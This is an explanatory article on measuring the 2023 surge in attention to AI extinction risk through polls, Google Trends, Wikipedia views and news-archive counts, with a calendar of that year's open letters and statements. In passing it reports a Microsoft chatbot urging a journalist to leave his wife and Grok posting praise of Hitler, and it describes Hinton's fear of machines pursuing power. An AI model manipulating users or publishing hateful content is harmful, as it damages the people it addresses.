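# Measuring the speed and size of the 2023 rise in attention to AI risk

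## What is being measured, and the dated events of 2023

Attention to AI risk means how much people, the press and governments notice the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. Before 2023, the gravest of those harms, human extinction, was mostly a subject for specialists. That year it reached newspapers, opinion polls and parliaments. Published figures for the rise include a 10-point increase in one poll and a near doubling of mentions in parliaments. These figures don't conflict, because they measure different things, and the size of the rise depends on which measure is used.

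### Four quantities that can move separately

Attention here means how much people, media or officials look at a subject, write about it or mention it, whatever they think of it. It can be measured by counting searches, newspaper articles or parliamentary speeches. For example, in June 2023 CJR's *Q&A* (2023), from the newsletter of the Columbia Journalism Review, quoted Emily Bender, a computational linguist who compared the AI industry's extinction warnings to a Scooby-Doo monster that should be unmasked. Bender holds that the warnings distract from harms such as data theft and bias. An article that quotes her still adds one to the count of articles on extinction risk, just as an article by someone who fears extinction does.

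Worry is the share of poll respondents who say they are concerned about a stated danger. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, cites a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. This figure doesn't measure how often those people think about AI, since a respondent can agree in a few seconds and not think about it again for a year.

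Salience is how high a subject ranks among the things people care about at a given moment. Someone who agrees that AI threatens humanity may well name prices or health care when a pollster asks for the country's most important problem. Because salience is a ranking, it can fall while worry about AI holds steady, for example when a war or a recession pushes AI down the list.

Official action is what governments do, such as a president issuing an order to federal agencies. A member of parliament's speech about AI counts as attention instead. In 2023, the two big open statements by prominent people came out in March and May, while the American executive order and the British summit on AI followed in October and November. The year's high point would therefore fall in the spring if measured by public warnings and in the autumn if measured by official action.

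### AI, AI risk and extinction risk

People who count mentions often merge three subjects, each narrower than the one before. AI in general covers everything anyone writes or searches about the technology, including product reviews and share prices. AI risk covers harm of any kind. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, names discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, damage to workers, weapons and environmental harm in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), and these are only the harms it regards as already present. Extinction risk from AI, the possibility that AI could end the human race, is a small part of AI risk.

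The growth of ChatGPT shows why a surge of interest in AI in general is not evidence of rising interest in extinction risk. OpenAI (2022) introduced the chatbot as a free research preview, and Murray (2023) reports that more than 100 million people were using it by January 2023. But neither of the year's two open statements existed yet, and a person can use ChatGPT for coding every day without ever having heard that some scientists fear AI could cause human extinction. Interest in extinction risk may have risen, fallen or stayed the same that winter; the number of users is compatible with all three. Murray also recalls that in February a Microsoft chatbot told a technology journalist to leave his wife. That story loosely counts as AI risk, since it concerns a product behaving badly, but it is not evidence of interest in extinction.

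Some articles are hard to classify. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI systems, left Google in May 2023, news reports emphasised different dangers. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) focused on fake content, lost jobs and "bad actors", with a remark about control further down. The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* gave more detail on his nightmare scenario, in which machines set their own sub-goals, including getting more power. Neither article contains the words "extinction" or "existential", so a count based on those words would exclude both, while a count of all articles on the dangers of AI would include both. Reasonable researchers could disagree about whether the BBC article should count towards extinction risk.

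### Size and speed

Size is how much a quantity changed, and there are several valid ways to state it. Fold change is the later value divided by the earlier one. A percentage-point change is the difference between two percentages. A share is a count divided by the total it comes from (the denominator), such as all the articles a newspaper printed that month.

An imaginary country has one newspaper and one pollster. In January the newspaper prints 5,000 articles, including 20 on AI risk. In May it prints 6,000, including 90 on AI risk. Over the same four months, the share of poll respondents worried about AI rises from 30% to 36%.

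| Invented measure | January | May | Fold change | Change in points | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of articles on AI risk | 20 | 90 | 4.5 | n/a | n/a |
| Their share of all articles | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.75 | 1.1 | 0.28 |
| Worry in the poll | 30% | 36% | 1.2 | 6 | 1.5 |

The raw count slightly overstates the change in the newspaper's interest, because the newspaper itself grew. The other two rows can mislead more. The newspaper moved about three times as much as the public by fold change (3.75 against 1.2), but the public moved more than five times as much as the newspaper by percentage points. Large fold changes are easier to reach from a small starting value, and a poll that starts at 30% cannot quadruple. A fold change from one kind of source should therefore never be compared with a point change from another.

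Speed can be measured as the change per month, as in the table's last column, or as the time from start to peak, which here is four months if January is the start and May the highest month. Both measures depend on the chosen start. If the newspaper's share had still been 0.4% in March, the rise would have taken two months, at 0.55 points a month, twice the speed in the table. An analyst who picks the start after looking at the curve can get very different speeds, so it is safer to fix the start in advance, by a rule or by a dated event.

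### The calendar

| Date | Event | Who was behind it | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | Release of ChatGPT | OpenAI | Nothing; a product launch |
| 14 March 2023 | Release of GPT-4, a more powerful model | OpenAI | Nothing; a product launch |
| 22 March 2023 on the page; in the press from 29 March | Open letter on a pause | Future of Life Institute | Six months without training systems stronger than GPT-4 |
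| 29 March 2023 | Magazine article | Eliezer Yudkowsky | A complete shutdown, since a pause would be too little |
| 1 May 2023 | News that Hinton has left Google | Geoffrey Hinton | No set demand; a warning |
| 30 May 2023 | One-sentence statement on extinction | Center for AI Safety | Global priority for the risk of extinction |
| End of October 2023 | Executive order on AI | US president Joe Biden | Action by federal agencies |
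| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | UK government | Talks between countries |

The ChatGPT date comes from a post that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made that day. The post appears in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

The pause letter's page is dated 22 March, which is a week too early for most purposes. Perrigo (2023), *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, has a timestamp of 04:01 UTC on 29 March, one minute past midnight in New York. Yudkowsky, writing in TIME that day, described the letter as "published today", and Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, wrote on 30 March that it had come out "yesterday". The likely reason for the discrepancy is that, according to the Future of Life Institute, the letter was under embargo and somebody shared it on social media too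 soon. Perrigo's article describes the list of signatories as of Tuesday, 28 March, so some people had evidently seen the letter by then. It is unclear how much earlier the leak began.

The letter became news on 29 March, so an analyst should use that date, with the 28th as a margin, rather than the 22 March date on its page. In any weekly series, 22 and 29 March fall in different weeks. If searches about AI danger had climbed on 24 March, an analyst using the earlier date would attribute the climb to the letter, even though the press had not yet reported it. GPT-4, released on 14 March, would be a more likely cause.

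Some of these events are also too close together to distinguish in a time series. News of the letter and Yudkowsky's article appeared on the same day, so even daily data cannot separate them. Monthly data are worse, because March contains GPT-4, the letter and the article. The letter also had only three days of March and the statement of 30 May only two days of May, so much of their coverage would fall in the following month. By early June, as CJR notes, Altman had also recently appeared before Congress to ask for regulation, so the spring had at least one prominent event that the calendar omits.

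### What the letter and the statement asked for

The two open statements differ in almost every respect that matters for counting. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) runs to several paragraphs and demands that all AI laboratories immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, marks to identify synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research. According to its FAQs, its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI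 researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the proposed pause covered neither AI research in general nor products already on the market.

The letter warns of propaganda, the automation of jobs, machine minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the loss of control over civilization. The word "replace" arguably implies extinction, but "extinction" never appears in the main text, and "existential" appears only in the titles of works in the notes. Most coverage of the letter therefore belongs under AI risk of any kind, and only some of it under extinction risk.

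Signature totals are a weak measure of worry because they have no denominator and the signatories chose themselves. Business Insider put the letter's signatories at 1,125, Mathews had more than 1,200 by 30 March, and the total on the letter's page has since reached 31,810. The early lists were also unreliable. Perrigo saw Altman's name appear and then vanish, and the institute admitted that people had maliciously added false names.

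Yudkowsky, who has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, declined to sign the letter because he thought it understated the problem and asked for too little, the opposite of most critics' objection. The title of his article, as Business Insider gives it, ends "We Need to Shut it All Down". He was concerned with what happens once AI becomes smarter than people, so his article is much closer to the topic of extinction risk than the letter is.

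Hinton's position was milder and less clear. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes his explanation on Twitter that he left Google so that he could discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He had not signed the March letter. He told one interviewer that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it, and he told the BBC that he did not think development should stop. The two remarks are compatible if "scaling up" means building ever larger systems and "development" means the whole field, but quoting only one or the other could give readers different impressions of his position.

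The Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May took the opposite approach to the March letter. It is a single sentence of 22 words asking that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it proposes no pause, regulator or deadline. The signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it, CJR explains, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, thought a long list of remedies would dilute the message. The preamble's stated aim, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes, is to "open up discussion" of severe risks that people find hard to raise. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta did. The center checked signatures by email or personal contact, a stricter procedure than the March letter used at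 first.

The statement is the easier of the two events to measure because it concerns only extinction risk. Any article that reports it clearly belongs in that count. The official events of the autumn again covered a mix of subjects. The American order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the dangers of the most powerful systems, while the British summit gave much of its time to misuse and loss of control, which are closer to extinction risk.

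## Measuring search interest

Searches are the closest thing to a daily record of what the public wants to know. The usual source is Google Trends, a free website that shows how the popularity of a search has changed since 2004. It scores popularity from 0 to 100, and the score is easy to mistake for a number of searches.

### How Google makes the score

Google takes a random sample of all searches. For each day, week or month, it calculates the term's share of all searches in the chosen place. It then sets the highest share in the chosen time window to 100 and expresses the others as percentages of it, rounded to whole numbers. In the invented example below, the last two columns show scores for the same weeks in two different windows.

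| Invented week | All searches | Searches for the term | Share, per million | Score, weeks 1–4 | Score, weeks 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 200 | 2 | 25 | 5 |
| 2 | 100 million | 400 | 4 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 million | 800 | 8 | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 120 million | 840 | 7 | 88 | 18 |
| 5 | 100 million | 4,000 | 40 | n/a | 100 |

People searched for the term more often in week 4 than in week 3, but its score fell because total searches grew faster. Readers can't recover the 800 searches from the scores alone, because a peak of 800 and a peak of 8 million both appear as 100.

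Adding week 5 cuts every earlier score to about a fifth, although nothing about those weeks has changed. Similarly, because searches for AI risk reached a record in the summer of 2025, April 2023 has a lower score on a chart that runs to the present than on a chart of 2023 alone. Two people can therefore quote different scores for the same month and both be right. Adding a more popular term to the chart also raises the maximum, as the Google News Initiative, Google's training programme for journalists, demonstrates in its lessons.

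This rescaling changes point differences but preserves fold changes, apart from rounding error. From week 1 to week 3, the score rises by 75 points in the shorter window and 15 in the longer one, but it quadruples in both. Because scores are rounded to whole numbers, a score of 5 can represent anything from 4.5 to 5.5. The longer window therefore puts the true fold change between about 3.5 and 4.6, while the shorter one puts it between 3.9 and 4.1. Including a later spike in the window makes estimates of earlier fold changes less precise.

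### Noise and zeros

Google renews its sample every day, so the same request can return different scores on different days. To measure how much this matters, Moon and Barlev, in *Google Search Data for Psychological Scientists*, downloaded the same American series on six days. They did this for a rare search ("I'm sad") and a common one (the subject of sadness), by day and by week, for single states and for the whole country. They measured agreement between the downloads with the intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect agreement. It averaged 0.95 for series without any zeros, 0.73 for series with up to 10% zeros, and 0.06 for series with more than 50% zeros, which makes series in that last group useless.

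A zero in Google Trends is a missing value. Google reports a 0 when too few people searched for the term to pass an undisclosed privacy threshold, and "<1" when interest is above that threshold but very low. The same week can have a score of 0 when retrieved one day and a high score when retrieved the next. Moon and Barlev describe a researcher who repeated one rare query, saw wild swings and concluded that researchers should give up on Google Trends, but they think the query was too rare.

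Searches for rare subjects such as extinction risk are the most likely to be reported as zero. If the 2022 values are all zero, a fold change from 2022 cannot be calculated, and replacing the zeros with ones can turn noise into a hundredfold rise. Using a wider region, a broader search term or longer intervals reduces the number of zeros, though monthly data would merge the events of March 2023. Google sets the interval by the length of the time window, with daily data for up to 270 days, weekly data for up to five years and monthly data beyond that.

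### Putting terms on a common scale

Google Trends sets the peak of each separately downloaded chart to 100. Charts of "AI risk" and "ChatGPT" can therefore look equally high even if one term is searched thousands of times more often. Researchers can compare the terms by requesting them together or by including the same familiar term in both requests.

Stewart (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, did this by hand for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He compared it to placing a familiar object in a product photo to show its size. He chose different familiar terms for each subject:

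| Subject | Place | Familiar terms | What Stewart read from the charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | US | Taylor Swift, Drake, Wordle | Above Swift and Drake since its release; about a third of Wordle |
| OpenAI | US | Blockbuster Video, Samsung | Usually below Blockbuster before ChatGPT; then up about 15-fold, to near Samsung |
| AI | World | Dinosaurs, birds | Roughly tripled in under a year, from the level of dinosaurs to that of birds |
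| AI alignment | World | Digital scent technology, colonization of the moon | Roughly quadrupled in two years, to about the level of moon colonization |

AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is the closest of the four subjects to extinction risk. Interest in it had been growing for some time when Stewart published on 23 February 2023, before GPT-4 and either open statement. Measuring the 2023 rise from early 2021 therefore includes growth that the spring's warnings could not have caused. Stewart also could not tell by eye whether the release of ChatGPT had any effect on searches for alignment, even though searches for OpenAI had risen 15-fold. This is the best early evidence that interest in AI products and interest in AI's dangers can grow at very different rates.

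He read the figures off the charts and did no statistical tests. The four comparisons can't be combined, because two are American, two are worldwide and no familiar term appears in all of them. Some of the terms would also soon be out of date as points of comparison. Taylor Swift began a huge concert tour on 17 March 2023, three days after the release of GPT-4, so ChatGPT could have fallen behind her even if searches for it had not declined.

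A familiar search term can link two charts even if interest in it changes over time. If both charts cover the same place and period, the term's peak represents the same level of interest in each, apart from sampling noise. For example, if "AI risk" peaks at half the height of the shared term in one chart and "AI extinction" peaks at a tenth of its height in the other, peak interest in "AI risk" was five times that in "AI extinction".

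The trouble comes when the shared term is far more popular than the others. West (2020), in *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series*, plotted searches for Munich together with four smaller Bavarian towns, and the score for the smallest, Arnstorf, was 0 in every week. His solution, Google Trends Anchor Bank, compares a rare term with a slightly more popular one, that one with a more popular one again, and so on. If *x* peaks at score *m*(*x*) and *y* at *m*(*y*) in the same request, the ratio between them is

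*r*(*x*, *y*) = *m*(*x*) / *m*(*y*),

and ratios multiply along a chain:

*r*(*x*, *z*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) × *r*(*y*, *z*).

West built his bank from 100 foods and dishes plus six very common website searches, requested in overlapping groups of five. He discarded any pair in which either peak was below 10, because rounding distorts small scores most. If two peaks are both rounded to 10, their true ratio could be anywhere from 0.90 to 1.11, and the error grows with each link in a chain of comparisons. Where several chains connected two terms, the program used the one with the least accumulated rounding error.

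To place a new term, the program compares it with a term from the middle of the bank. If their popularity differs too much, it repeats the comparison within the more or less popular half. The Bavarian towns needed two requests each on average. On this scale, Munich had about 2% of the peak popularity of "facebook", the most popular search West found, and Arnstorf about 0.003%. A bank is valid for only one place and one time window, which is why *Can online attention signals help fact-checkers fact-check?* (2021) used a separate one for each country. The method removes zeros caused by rounding but not those caused by the privacy threshold, so a search that almost nobody makes still shows as zero.

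Google (2025) announced a programming interface whose scores keep one scale across requests, though they are still not search counts. Google still describes it as a test version for a limited number of developers. It covers only the last 1,800 days, so from November 2027 the data will no longer include the release of ChatGPT or any baseline from before it.

### Choosing the term

Google Trends treats a space as "and", so the query *ai risk* counts every search that contains both words in any order, including a bank employee's search for AI credit risk software. Quotation marks limit the count to searches containing the exact phrase, but this lowers the volume and produces more zeros.

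Searches for "AI safety" may also be about products, such as cameras that watch for accidents on building sites, and from the autumn of 2023 the phrase was part of the name of the British summit. "Existential risk" covers asteroids and engineered pandemics as well as AI, and it is a specialist's phrase; a frightened member of the public is more likely to type "will AI kill us". Even a person's name can attract searches for different reasons. People had reason to look up Geoffrey Hinton in May 2023, when he left Google, and again in October 2024, when he won a Nobel Prize in physics. Some analysts have counted searches such as "is ai legal" as signs of anxiety, but someone who wants to sell AI-generated pictures might type the same words.

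Instead of a literal search term, an analyst can choose a topic, Google's grouping of related searches, which is meant to include misspellings and translations. Topics can also separate searches for apple the fruit from searches for Apple the company. But Google doesn't publish which searches each topic includes, and Moon and Barlev found that topics often fail to cover all languages. Using both is worthwhile for the 2023 rise, because a rise that appears in the topic but not in any plausible search term is suspect.

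Searches for even a well-chosen term can jump for no known reason. Searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August, and the next day returned to their earlier path of slow growth. The European Commission opened a consultation on its rules for high-risk AI systems on 6 June, but that was a day after the rise began, and a six-week consultation would have ended two weeks before the drop. Interest driven by news also tends to fade over days rather than stop overnight. Automated searches are a plausible cause, though nobody seems to have confirmed this. Google warns that it may leave such searches in the data even after detecting them, because removing them would alert the spammers.

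Searches for AI risk reached their record high in the same eight weeks. One estimate attributed about 70% of that peak to a scandal in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted praise of Hitler. If something artificial raised the search figures throughout the period, the scandal accounts for a smaller share. Analyses of the 2023 rise can avoid this problem by using only data from before June 2025.

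### What an analysis of the 2023 searches found

The most detailed published analysis of searches for extinction risk in 2023 was designed to test whether attention to extinction risk draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias, not to measure the rise in searches. It used Google data from 1 January 2022 onward and treated spring 2023 as the period when extinction risk was in the news.

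A boom in AI could raise interest in both extinction risk and bias, and the two would then rise together even if neither affected the other. The analysis therefore held interest in AI in general constant. Written as an equation, the model is roughly

interest in a topic = *b* × interest in extinction risk + *c* × interest in AI in general + everything else,

where *b* is the effect in question. The estimate is only right if "everything else" is unrelated to whatever else drives interest in extinction risk. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how far a series typically strays from its own average. An effect of 0.3 moves a topic from the middle of its range to about the 62nd percentile, which is modest.

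| Topic | Effect of interest in extinction risk (95% interval) | Change after the spring, compared with the months between ChatGPT's release and the spring |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39) | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 (−0.16 to 0.30) | −0.5 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 (0.20 to 0.59) | −0.1 |
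| Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI | +0.3 (0.06 to 0.49) | +0.3 |

The analysis covered 14 topics, and for ten of them the interval includes zero. It concluded that extinction risk had not reduced interest in present harms, with copyright as a possible exception. Its figures also show a tiny reduction for "AI ethics". As a check, the model also estimated the effect on interest in people known for warning about AI, where a positive effect is expected. The estimate was positive for Stuart Russell (0.3), Max Tegmark (0.2), Nick Bostrom (0.1) and Yudkowsky (0.1), but not for the less famous Paul Christiano (−0.1).

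The analysis mentions in passing that searches for extinction risk climbed quickly in the spring of 2023 and then fell back towards their average. It gives no fold change, and one can't be worked out from its charts because it standardised every series. Standardising rescales each curve so that all of them vary by the same amount, so a topic with a few thousand searches can look as large as one with millions. The charts are good evidence of when interest peaked and that it faded, but they don't show how large it was.

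According to the analysis itself, its model is inaccurate and copyright is a much broader subject than AI. The model probably leaves out events that affect both sides of the equation, such as a congressional hearing that prompts people to look up extinction and bias on the same evening. Search interest each week resembles that of the week before, so there are fewer independent observations than data points. Unless the model allowed for that, its intervals are too narrow.

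### Wikipedia page views as a real count

Wikipedia publishes daily view counts for each article, whereas Google does not publish absolute search counts. Deseret News (2023) reported that the English article on ChatGPT drew nearly 50 million views that year, more than any other, and between 100,000 and 400,000 on nearly every day of the first half of the year. Across all languages, the total passed 78 million. Fortune (2023) printed the Wikimedia Foundation's list of the 25 most-read articles, with counts up to 28 November, in which the film *Barbie* had 18,051,077 views. The ChatGPT article thus had more than two and a half times as many views as the article on the year's biggest film. Because these are absolute counts, they can be compared directly, without a shared search term to link separate comparisons.

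The figures above cover AI in general. For extinction risk, the relevant Wikipedia article is the one on existential risk from AI, and Wikimedia's public page-view tool gives its daily views. The tool counts views by title, so if editors have renamed an article, the analyst has to add the views under its old names. Wikipedia readers are also a more curious group than people who type a worried question into Google, since they have already found an encyclopedia article on the subject.

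Wikipedia's total traffic changes over time, so comparing an article's views across years requires adjusting for it. King's College London reports concerns that AI-written summaries in search results use Wikipedia's text and draw readers away from it, so a fall in views since 2023 could reflect a change in how people look things up. In *AI Ate the Future*, Poleg divides views of the "Artificial intelligence" article by total views of a fixed list of 20 articles on future-related topics, which largely cancels out a general decline in traffic. That share rose from 28.4% in 2019 to 41.0% in 2025, an increase by a factor of 1.4. But the figures are annual and cover AI as a whole, so they cannot show how attention to AI risk changed in spring 2023.

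### Readings since 2023, and how to take one

No published series appears to measure searches for extinction risk on one scale from 2023 to 2026. The closest is a quarterly index of searches for ten kinds of AI risk, mentioned on the Manifold prediction market page *Which types of AI risks will see a growth in global attention*. The page lists extinction and loss of control among three risks for which searches grew in the latest quarter. It gives no amounts, and growth over one quarter doesn't show whether searches are above or below their May 2023 level.

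An analyst who wants a figure for the 2023 rise has to produce it, and the faults described above suggest a procedure:

1. Choose one country and a window from January 2022 to December 2023. That yields weekly data, eleven months of them from before ChatGPT.
2. Write down the search terms before looking at any chart. A reasonable list has a broad phrase ("AI risk"), a narrow one ("AI extinction"), Google's topic for existential risk from AI if there is one, and a name.
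3. Put the same extra term in every request. It should be about as popular as the terms under study and have nothing to do with AI.
4. Repeat the downloads on several days and average them. Reject any series with more than a few zeros, and report the rejection, since it is a finding about how rare the search was.
5. Divide the average score for the eleven weeks from 26 March to 10 June 2023 by the average for a baseline. Do this once with the weeks before ChatGPT's release and once with the weeks between New Year and GPT-4. The gap between the two answers is growth that came before the spring.
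6. Calculate the same ratio from Wikipedia views. Agreement between the two sources makes a quirk of Google's sampling an unlikely explanation.
7. Keep the downloaded files and publish them with the dates of retrieval, because Google will draw a different sample tomorrow.

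## Counting news articles

Unlike searches, which show what people wanted to know about AI, news archives show what editors chose to publish. Archives give actual totals, so fold changes and shares are simple to calculate. The hard part is deciding which articles to count. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made most of the choices that any news count requires in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They estimate that human extinction or the collapse of civilisation came up in about 7% of the articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that reported harms from AI.

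### Choosing an archive

Nexis is a subscription database that holds the full text of newspapers going back decades. GDELT (Global Data on Events, Location and Tone) is a free project that monitors online news around the world and supplies links to articles, though not their text. Media Cloud is an open-source collection of online news with lists of outlets by country. Allaham and colleagues used GDELT to find articles and a Media Cloud list to decide which outlets to keep:

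| Step | Articles left |
|---|---|
| GDELT links matching any of 41 AI keywords | 1,218,058 |
| National outlets on the Media Cloud list | 235,636 |
| Outlets with a usable rating of political leaning | 163,314 |
| Text successfully downloaded | 42,853 |
| At least one harm from AI reported | 16,312 |
| Extinction or collapse among the harms | about 1,180 |

The first big cut was deliberate and removed company and technical blogs. Three quarters of the remaining links were then lost at the download step because the articles sat behind paywalls or sign-up pages, or had disappeared from the web. The sample therefore leans towards free news sites. Older pages have also had more time to disappear, so a count that depends on downloading pages today could understate the early years and exaggerate the rise.

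The count can also rise because the archive has added outlets. Suppose an archive covers 100 newspapers in 2012 and 300 in 2023, and each newspaper prints two articles a year on extinction risk. The count rises from 200 to 600, although no newspaper has changed its coverage. The safest remedy is to count only the outlets that the archive covers for the whole period. Dividing by the total number of articles in the archive also helps, but only if the new outlets resemble the old ones. Adding technology magazines, for example, would raise the share of articles on AI.

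### Writing the search string

A string that is too narrow misses articles on the subject. The Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May 2023 contains the words "risk of extinction", so a reporter could quote it in full and never write "existential risk". A wider string might be:

`("existential risk" OR "existential threat" OR "human extinction" OR "risk of extinction") AND ("artificial intelligence" OR "AI")`

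A search for articles that call AI an existential threat will also return some that have nothing to do with human extinction, such as one in which a publisher calls AI an existential threat to newspapers. The search terms for AI can cause errors too. Allaham and colleagues' list of 41 keywords includes "virtual reality" and "weapons system", which can bring in articles that don't mention AI. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a University of Málaga study of headlines in four languages, had to search for "AI" in capitals because "ai" is a French verb form, and had to include the spelling "A.I." for *The New York Times*. Its search for Google's chatbot Bard also found headlines about Shakespeare.

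### Removing copies

News agencies sell the same report to many newspapers, and newspaper chains run one article in several local titles. If 40 papers print an agency's report on the May statement, the archive returns 40 hits for one piece of writing. These copies belong in a count of exposure, because 40 editors chose to run the report and the readers of 40 papers could see it, but not in a count of how many journalists took up the subject. Copies also cluster around big events, so leaving them in makes the peaks taller.

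The Málaga study started with 1,956 headlines and kept 1,682 after removing duplicates, false hits and articles in the wrong language, a cut of 14%. Comparing opening paragraphs finds more duplicates than matching headlines, because editors often write their own headline for an agency report.

### Dividing by the right total

Dividing the number of articles on extinction by all articles gives extinction's share of the news, while dividing it by articles on AI gives its share of AI coverage. These shares can move in opposite directions. If extinction articles triple and AI articles quintuple while the total number of articles stays the same, extinction's share of the news triples but its share of AI coverage falls by 40%.

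The total number of articles should come from the same outlets and dates as the count of articles about AI risk. A national statistic on newspaper output is unsuitable because the archive may hold only some of that output.

### Checking a sample by hand

No string is accurate enough to trust unchecked, so the analyst reads a random sample and estimates two rates. Precision is the share of counted articles that really belong in the count. Recall is the share of all the articles that belong in it that the search found. Together they correct the total:

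true number ≈ number found × precision / recall.

Raising one usually lowers the other. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, paid three people to label each paragraph that mentioned AI in *The New York Times*. They then tested how many votes a paragraph should need before it counted as expressing a concern, using military applications of AI as the test case:

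| Votes required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Fast and Horvitz chose the one-vote rule because concerns such as losing control of AI were so rare that a stricter rule would have left little to count. Recall is perfect in the top row because they looked for missed paragraphs only among those that at least one person had flagged, and a one-vote rule accepts all of those. They acknowledge that true recall is lower.

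The sample should include articles from every year, since a phrase can change meaning. "Existential risk" in a 2012 newspaper may well refer to several dangers, including AI, while in June 2023 it is much more likely to refer to AI alone. Applying a single precision rate to the whole period would then overstate the early counts and understate the rise.

Whoever reads the sample should also note whether each article supports the idea that AI could cause extinction, only reports it, or rejects it. Articles that reject it, like the one that quotes Emily Bender, count as attention but not as worry.

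### A Nexis search in June 2023

Brigitte Nerlich, who writes about the language of science on a University of Nottingham blog, searched Nexis on 8 June 2023 for *'existential risk' AND AI OR 'artificial intelligence'*. She found over 2,000 items in English-language news since 2005, about 200 of them in UK newspapers (Nerlich 2023, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*). She dates the upturn to around 2017, though her graph's caption puts it after 2018.

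Her search string has no brackets, so a database could parse it in two ways. It could find articles that contain "existential risk" and either name for AI, which is evidently what she wanted. Or it could find articles that contain both "existential risk" and "AI", plus every article that contains "artificial intelligence". Her total of 2,000 items since 2005 is too small for the second reading, because GDELT returned more than a million links for AI keywords in under three years.

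The search does show that the press covered AI risk well before 2023. The earliest British article Nerlich found is a *Daily Telegraph* piece from October 2007 about a television series on the future. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk brought more coverage in 2012, and well-known scientists and entrepreneurs gave warnings in 2014 and 2015. Coverage began to rise about five years before ChatGPT.

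Nerlich's post gives no figures by year, so readers can't calculate a fold change in attention from it. It also gives no denominator, which leaves at least three explanations for the upturn: newspapers wrote more about extinction risk, they wrote more about AI in general, or Nexis added more sources. Her own suggestion, advances in machine learning and growing ethical concern about algorithms, fits either of the first two. She ran the search on 8 June, only nine days after the Center for AI Safety's statement. Less than half of 2023 had passed, so a chart by calendar year would make 2023 look too low beside 2022.

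The British hits she describes are also mixed. The Cambridge centre studied climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology as well as AI. A *Guardian* article of April 2020 about the philosopher Toby Ord covered risks ranging from supervolcanoes to microbes. In June 2023 *The Independent* quoted the astronomer Martin Rees as saying that AI posed a "pandemic-scale threat" but would not wipe out humanity. Nerlich also notes that her original results did not include a BBC summary of the 30 May statement, although it was directly on the subject.

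Fixing the count would take an afternoon or two. An analyst could choose newspapers that Nexis covers for the whole period, then record how many articles each year match the string and how many mention AI at all. The ratio would show whether articles about existential risk became a larger share of AI coverage in 2017 or only increased in proportion to it.

### Thirty years of one newspaper

Fast and Horvitz avoided a changing set of outlets by using only *The New York Times*. They collected more than 3 million articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 and kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". After the labelling described above, they discarded paragraphs that had little to do with AI, grouped the rest by article, and divided the number of these articles each year by the total the newspaper published that year.

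The share of articles discussing AI fell after 1987, when enthusiasm for the technology collapsed, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It began to rise steeply in late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one across the period, and both grew in number after 2009.

For specific hopes and fears they changed the denominator to articles on AI. By this measure, fear of losing control of AI had become more than three times as common in recent years as in the 1980s. The increase as a share of all news depends on how much AI coverage grew as well, because the two ratios multiply:

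share of all articles = share of AI articles × AI's share of all articles.

If AI's share of the newspaper's articles doubled and the share of AI articles that discuss risk tripled, the share of all its articles that discuss AI risk would rise sixfold.

Even so, Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of losing control in 30 years, or about eight a year in a newspaper that printed roughly 100,000 articles a year. Some of the 231 are probably mistakes, given the one-vote rule. Because the starting count was so low, the tripling is better evidence that mentions increased than of how much they increased. The series shows that fear about control was already growing, but it stops more than six years before ChatGPT, so it has no 2022 value from which to measure the 2023 rise.

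### Across the release of ChatGPT

The Málaga researchers studied ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of five countries, for six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. Headlines about AI rose from 273 to 1,409, a 5.16-fold increase. These counts are not adjusted for the newspapers' total output, but that output is unlikely to have grown fivefold in half a year, so most of the rise is probably real. The counts measure interest in AI in general, not AI risk specifically.

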